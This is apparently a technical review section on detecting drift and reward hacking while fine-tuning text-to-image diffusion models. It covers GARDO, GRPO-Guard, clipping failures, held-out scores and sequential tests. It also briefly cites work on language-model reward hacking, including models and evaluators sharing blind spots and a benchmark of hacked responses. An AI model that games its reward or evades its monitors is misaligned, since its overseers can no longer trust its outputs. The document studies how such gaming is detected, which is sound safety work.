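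## Detecting drift during a training run

When Passaro and colleagues compared methods at equal reward, none kept all of the pretrained model's variety, so developers still need to detect drift during training. They cannot detect it from the training reward, which rises whether or not the images improve. They can instead monitor disagreement between reward models, the estimated KL divergence, and the probability ratios that policy-gradient methods calculate at each denoising step. They can also compare newly generated images with the pretrained model's.

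### When judges disagree about an image

GARDO, the method that He and colleagues designed to avoid penalising every image, looks for images that do suspiciously well on the training reward. It ranks each image in the batch three times, by the training reward, the aesthetic score and ImageReward, and calculates

U = w − ½·(w₁ + w₂)

w is the share of the batch that the image scores higher than on the training reward, and w₁ and w₂ are the same shares for the two auxiliary rewards. If an image scores higher than 95% of the batch on spelling but only 10% on the aesthetic score and 20% on ImageReward, U is 0.95 − 0.15 = 0.80. Using ranks makes the three rewards comparable even though their scales differ.

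GARDO applies its KL penalty only to the images with the highest U, about 10% of the total. The penalty pulls the denoising steps that produced a flagged image back towards the reference model, without lowering that image's reward. This needs no extra images, and the two auxiliary models add very little computation.

The 10% of images that GARDO flags is a preset share, so it doesn't estimate how many images exploit the reward. GARDO flags the same share at the first step, before the model has changed. The published examples of flagged images have high training rewards and low scores on other measures, but they provide little evidence of the formula's accuracy because it selects images for roughly that pattern.

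The flagged share grows by a tenth when the batch's average U is higher than in any of the last 20 rounds, and shrinks by a tenth when it is lower than in all of them. As the formula is written, however, this average does not measure disagreement. Without ties, the average rank in a batch is the same under every reward, so the average U is zero however much the judges disagree. Ties in the training reward lower the average, so the flagged share could shrink just because more images receive the top score. The spread of U across the batch would be a better measure of overall disagreement.

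Ranks within a batch also don't show changes that affect every image equally. If training blurs all the backgrounds, both auxiliary scores may fall sharply while the order of the images stays the same. A developer could detect this by ranking new images against a saved set that the pretrained model generated from the same prompts.

### GARDO's results

GARDO also resets the reference model from time to time and multiplies each positive advantage by the image's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group, which gives more weight to good images that are unusual. He et al. also ran GARDO without this diversity step.

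| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Steps | GenEval | Spelling | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | – | 0.63 | 0.58 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| Scenes, no diversity step | 2,000 | 0.95 | 0.63 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| Scenes, full GARDO | 2,000 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 9.27 | 24.95 |
| Spelling, no diversity step | 600 | 0.63 | 0.91 | 9.22 | 19.89 |
| Spelling, full GARDO | 600 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.60 |
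| Spelling, full GARDO | 1,400 | 0.60 | 0.96 | 9.51 | 21.03 |

At a GenEval score of 0.95, full GARDO had an HPSv3 of 9.27 and a diversity of 24.95, compared with 6.73 and 15.6 for the unpenalised run described earlier. It learned about as fast, and after training on one to nine objects it was more accurate at drawing ten (38% compared with 28%).

The diversity figure is less impressive than it looks because GARDO trained on almost the same quantity that the table reports. Both the diversity step and the evaluation measure cosine distances between DINOv3 features. Without the diversity step, diversity was lower than in the pretrained model on both tasks. When the team applied full GARDO to DiffusionNFT, HPSv3 rose to 12.17 while diversity fell to 14.57, a third below the pretrained level.

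These runs do not test whether U picks the right images. A penalty of 0.04 on a tenth of the images averages 0.004 per image, less than half the 0.01 that the team used for its ordinary penalty. He and colleagues do not report results for a uniform penalty of 0.004 or for a penalty of 0.04 on a random tenth of the images, and either might have worked nearly as well.

### Resetting the reference model

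GARDO replaces its reference model with a copy of the current model whenever the KL estimate exceeds 0.0001, or after 100 steps without a reset. He et al. argue that a fixed reference becomes a worse guide as the model improves. But the reset loosens the constraint when the KL estimate indicates a large change, whereas an alarm would prompt the developer to stop or investigate.

The penalty measures only the distance since the last reset, so it no longer limits the total distance from the original model. Suppose the model's output is a single number, normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and the reference is reset each time the mean moves by 0.1. The KL divergence from the current reference never exceeds 0.1²/2 = 0.005. After 20 moves in the same direction, the mean has shifted by 2, and the divergence from the original model is 2²/2 = 2. That is 400 times the largest divergence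 from any one reference, and 20 times the sum of all 20 divergences, which is 0.1.

A reward that keeps favouring the same kind of image pushes the model in a consistent direction, whereas moves in random directions would largely cancel out. A run of 2,000 steps includes about 20 or more resets, and there is no limit on the number in a longer run.

Developers can reset the reference model and still monitor the total distance from the original model. GARDO trains a LoRA correction, so switching it off recovers the original model, and comparing the two models' predictions takes one extra pass through the network.

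Even an accurate KL estimate does not show whether the change is good or bad. Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, argue that a KL penalty mainly delays reward hacking, because images from their runs with and without it had similar faults, judged by eye, at comparable rewards. The Flow-GRPO experiments are evidence against this, since the penalised models had much better held-out scores than the unpenalised ones at the same GenEval score. Either way, no single KL value separates healthy runs from hacked ones, so a threshold has to come from earlier runs with the same model, reward and training method.

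### Why clipping can fail

Policy-gradient methods limit each update by clipping the ratio of a denoising step's new probability to its old one. Training stops raising a step's probability once the ratio exceeds 1 + ε if the image has a positive advantage, and stops lowering it once the ratio falls below 1 − ε if the advantage is negative.

In *GRPO-Guard*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) recorded the ratios at each denoising step in Flow-GRPO, with ε = 0.0001, and found that only the lower limit worked. No ratio exceeded the upper limit at any step, and nearly all the clipping at the lower limit occurred at the last step. Training could therefore keep reinforcing high-scoring images without being clipped.

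Their explanation starts from the Gaussian form of each step. Let d be the difference between the two models' means, s the standard deviation of the step's noise, and z the noise that the sampler drew. Then

ln(ratio) = −‖d‖²/(2s²) − d·z/s

The first term equals minus the KL divergence between the old and new versions of the step, so it is always negative and grows in magnitude with the size of the update. The second term averages zero. Its spread is ‖d‖/s, which tends to be largest at the last steps, where s is small. A single clipping range is therefore too tight for some steps and too loose for others.

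If the software averages the log-probability over all the numbers in the compressed image instead of adding them up, that would explain why no ratio exceeded the upper limit. The formula alone does not explain it. The average of a true probability ratio, over samples from the old model, is always exactly 1, so if the true ratios all lay within about 0.001 of 1, as the team reports, they would fall almost evenly on both sides. With 65,536 numbers and ‖d‖/s = 10, the total log-ratio has a mean of −50 and a standard deviation of 10. Dividing by 65,536 gives a mean of −0.00076 and a standard deviation of 0.00015, which puts the upper limit of +0.0001 more than five standard deviations above the mean.

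GRPO-Guard removes the negative term and multiplies the rest by s, which leaves −d·z. It also reweights the steps, because gradient size varied about 20-fold between them. After the correction, it varied about 2.5-fold.

Logging the share of ratios clipped on each side takes almost no extra compute, since training already calculates the ratios. An upper share that stays at zero is a warning that the safeguard isn't working. But the ratios measure only how far the model has moved since it generated the current batch, so many small updates can add up to a large drift without producing an unusual ratio. They also don't measure whether the images have improved.

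### A composite held-out score

Wang and colleagues judged the images themselves with a "gold score" built from three preference models, HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward. They divided each preference model's score by the score it gave the pretrained diffusion model, then averaged the results, so the pretrained diffusion model scores 1. For the scene and spelling tasks, they used PickScore as the held-out check during training and reported the gold score for particular checkpoints. In each pair below, the first number is for ordinary Flow-GRPO or DanceGRPO and the second is for GRPO-Guard.

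| Model and training reward | Training reward | PickScore | Composite score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, scenes | 0.94, 0.95 | 20.4, 20.9 | 0.84, 0.89 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, spelling | 0.94, 0.93 | 20.8, 21.3 | 0.88, 0.99 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, PickScore | 23.1, 23.3 | – | 1.16, 1.20 |
| FLUX.1 [dev], scenes | 0.80, 0.81 | 21.2, 21.7 | 0.88, 1.02 |
| FLUX.1 [dev], spelling | 0.90, 0.89 | 21.5, 21.8 | 0.96, 1.02 |

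GRPO-Guard's composite score was higher in every comparison, at almost the same training reward. But for scenes on Stable Diffusion 3.5, it recovered only 5 of the 16 points that ordinary training had lost, so faulty clipping was not the only problem. GRPO-Guard also used a lower learning rate, which could account for part of the improvement. In a spelling comparison in the supplement to *GRPO-Guard*, both methods had a KL penalty of 0.04, and GRPO-Guard again had the higher composite score.

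PickScore clearly indicated drift on Stable Diffusion 3.5, where it fell from 21.5 to 20.4 in the ordinary scenes run. In the two FLUX.1 runs, it fell only from 21.6 to 21.2 and 21.5, although example images from DanceGRPO had visible horizontal and vertical stripes. A developer waiting for a half-point drop would have missed the drift in both FLUX.1 runs.

The composite score gave no warning in the run trained on PickScore. It rose to 1.16 while faces became almost identical across seeds and bodies became distorted. About two-thirds of the rise came from ImageReward, whose zero point is arbitrary, so dividing by the pretrained value gives it an arbitrary weight. Measuring each change in standard deviations would fix the weighting, but the score would still be insensitive to variety because all three models rate images one at a time. This is also why held-out scores could rise while FLUX.1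 collapsed.

Sometimes a more specific measurement can track the failure. In the spelling run, text filled a growing share of each picture until little else remained. The area of the text reader's bounding boxes would have shown this directly.

### Testing new images against the pretrained model

A more general check is to generate images at regular intervals and compare them with the pretrained model's. This requires two sets of seeds. A small fixed set lets a person see what has changed, because each checkpoint starts from the same prompts and noise. A statistical test needs seeds that were not used for the reference images, as does a baseline that compares two sets of images from the same model. The images should also come from the normal sampler, not the shortened one used in training.

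The number of images needed depends on how small a change the developer wants to detect. Suppose the test compares average held-out scores, treats all images as independent, and allows a 5% chance of a false alarm. Each set then needs about 12.4/δ² images for an 80% chance of detecting a fall of δ standard deviations. That is about 50 images for a fall of half a standard deviation, 310 for a fifth and 1,240 for a tenth. For diversity, the test should compare similarities between images generated from the same prompt.

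Because fine-tuning is supposed to change the model, a test for any difference at all will eventually raise an alarm in every successful run. One solution is to use unrelated prompts, as described earlier. Another is to test for a specific kind of harm. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) describes a test for models already in use that raises an alarm only when a chosen measure of error gets worse. For an image model, the test could raise an alarm only when a held-out score falls by more than a fixed tolerance.

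### Repeated checks and false alarms

A 5% false-alarm rate is reasonable for a single check. In a run with 40 independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. Dividing the 5% by 40 keeps the overall chance below 5%, but detecting a fall of a fifth of a standard deviation then takes about 750 images per set instead of about 310. Forty checks would need about 30,000 images from the model in training.

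Reusing the same reference images also means that the checks are not independent. If the images' average score happens to be too high, every later checkpoint will seem to have got worse. In *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, Kuang and Xia (2026) derive a correction for this dependence. They also prove that a fixed reference sample limits the power of any test that makes no assumptions about the distribution, no matter how much new data arrives.

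Image models can avoid that limit because the pretrained model can generate new reference images at each check. A betting test is a good way to use these images. In each round, a classifier trained on earlier rounds receives one new image from each model and predicts which came from the fine-tuned one. The test starts with one unit of money and bets half of its current total on each prediction, so a correct prediction multiplies the total by 1.5 and a wrong one multiplies it by 0.5.

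If the models are identical, the classifier is right half the time, and the expected total stays at 1. The chance that the total ever reaches 100 is then at most 1%, however often the developer checks it. If the classifier is always right, 12 pairs are enough to reach 100. If it is right 60% of the time, the best stake is a fifth of the total, and reaching 100 takes roughly 230 pairs.

*Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (2022) applies the same principle to streams of camera images by predicting which of two images is more recent. With a threshold of 100, the method raised two false alarms in 300 flight-simulator trials that had no shift. In another experiment, it detected a changed camera angle in all 100 trials, after an average of 21.8 time steps.

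*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) compares a test of this kind with repeated use of an ordinary two-sample test. On three unchanged language models, the false-alarm rates were 4.2%, 0% and 0% for the new test, and 8.3%, 0% and 8.3% for the ordinary one. The nonzero rates would match just one or two alarms in 24 tests, so the mathematical guarantee is stronger evidence than the experiment.

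### Training on the monitor

If a held-out score reveals a problem, adding that score to the training reward may improve the images, but the score will no longer be an independent check. A high score may then only mean that training has raised the score without making the images better.

In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) try to use detectors in training without optimizing for them. They trained a reward model on about 5 million human votes on pairs of generated images, collected by Arena, the company where they work. When they trained FLUX.2-dev on that reward alone, the reward kept rising while image quality levelled off and then declined.

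They therefore had a vision-language model look for faults that had appeared in earlier runs. The model can detect garbled text from a single image. To detect excessive photorealism, it compares the image with one that the frozen original model made from the same prompt. It judges each pair in both orders to cancel any preference for the first or second position. Another model decides in advance which faults matter for each prompt, because photorealism is a fault only if the user asked for something else.

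If a detector finds a relevant fault, training replaces the image's normalised preference reward z with

z − max(z, 0)

so a reward of 1.5 becomes 0, while a reward of −0.5 stays the same. An image earns nothing for passing the detector. This removes the incentive to produce features that the detector likes, but training still favours faults that the detector misses. If two equally flawed images both have a preference reward of 1.5 and the detector flags only one, the other keeps its full reward. Over many updates, undetected faults can become more common, and the detector's alarm rate can fall without any improvement in the images.

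GARDO is exposed to the same effect, though less directly. It doesn't maximise the auxiliary rewards, but it is more likely to penalise images that score poorly on them. Its aesthetic and ImageReward results are therefore weaker evidence than its HPSv3 results. It is safest to keep at least one measure out of both training and the choice of settings and checkpoint.

### Judges with the same blind spots

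Disagreement between judges is useful only when they make different mistakes. Suppose a picture of a sign includes a hand with seven fingers but scores higher than 95% of the batch on spelling, 92% on the aesthetic score and 90% on ImageReward. U is then only 0.04, and GARDO treats the picture as trustworthy. In the artefact test by Hong and colleagues, several existing rewards often failed to give the clean image in a pair the higher score, so this is a realistic concern.

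If three judges each miss the fault in 20% of flawed images, and their mistakes are independent, all three miss it in only 0.8% of those images. If they make the same mistakes, all three miss it in 20%, and adding more judges of the same kind does not help. Preference models are likely to share mistakes because many learned from similar votes or use similar image encoders.

Updating the judges may not solve the problem. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey mostly about language models, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn that models and their evaluators often come to share blind spots as they adapt to each other. A useful second judge should therefore measure something different, such as feature distances between images generated from the same prompt. It is still important for people to look at samples, because they can notice faults that nobody has thought to measure.

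### When to stop

Early stopping is the simplest response to an alarm, and developers already use it. *DiT-Air* credits it with reducing structural artefacts and making images match their prompts better. Liang and colleagues recommend it even when training combines several rewards. In their experiments, training on GenEval alone often removed the background, and adding HPSv2.1 preserved richer scenes. But with enough training, such shortcuts could still dominate.

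In the penalised DiffusionNFT run described earlier, HPSv3 fell between steps 400 and 1,200 but stayed above its pretrained value, while GenEval kept rising. Stopping at the highest HPSv3 would mean choosing step 400 over step 1,200, whereas stopping only when HPSv3 drops below its pretrained value would allow training past step 1,200. Neither rule would have detected the loss of diversity, which was already severe at step 400.

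GRPO-Guard (Wang et al.) cautions that early stopping can end training before the model has learned all it could. Random variation in the score adds to this risk, because a developer who stops at the first fall may end the run while the images are still improving. Waiting for several falls in a row reduces the risk but delays the response to real drift.

Saving every checkpoint avoids most of this trade-off, and LoRA corrections are small enough that saving them all takes little storage. The developer can let the run continue, then compare the saved models on new prompts and seeds. The comparison needs new samples because the best-scoring of 40 checkpoints is probably ahead partly by luck. When every checkpoint is saved, monitoring during the run mainly saves computation.

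Stopping also leaves the faulty reward unchanged, as *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) points out. Running the same training again for longer would probably produce the same failure.

### Which signals have known error rates

None of the image-training signals described here has a measured rate of missed or false alarms for a whole run. GARDO's disagreement score and KL trigger, GRPO-Guard's ratios, and the vetoes by Ban and colleagues are parts of training methods, and their developers evaluated them by the resulting models. Ban and colleagues report that people agreed with one of their classifiers on 89.5% of decisions, but it classifies how literally to take a prompt and does not look for hacking. Liu and colleagues' survey of GRPO methods lists GARDO and GRPO-Guard as ways to mitigate reward hacking, not to detect it.

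Researchers have measured error rates for detectors, such as ArtifactReward, that look for flaws in single images. Those rates do not show how soon such a detector would reveal that a run had begun to drift. The sequential tests have known false-alarm rates, but researchers ran the experiments on language models and camera streams.

Language models also have a benchmark for detecting reward hacking. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models as detectors on about 5,000 responses. The best one ranked a hacked response above a clean one 96% of the time. False-alarm rates ranged from 2.2% to 35.3%. The four strongest detectors with complete results were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on long tasks involving tools. Image models do not seem to have an equivalent benchmark.

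Such a benchmark would need complete training runs in which people have marked when the images began to get worse, and healthy runs to measure false alarms. Collecting enough runs would be expensive. If a detector raised no false alarms in 20 healthy runs, its actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 14% per run, at 95% confidence. At the speed He and colleagues report, 20 runs of 2,000 steps would take eight A800 GPUs more than three weeks.
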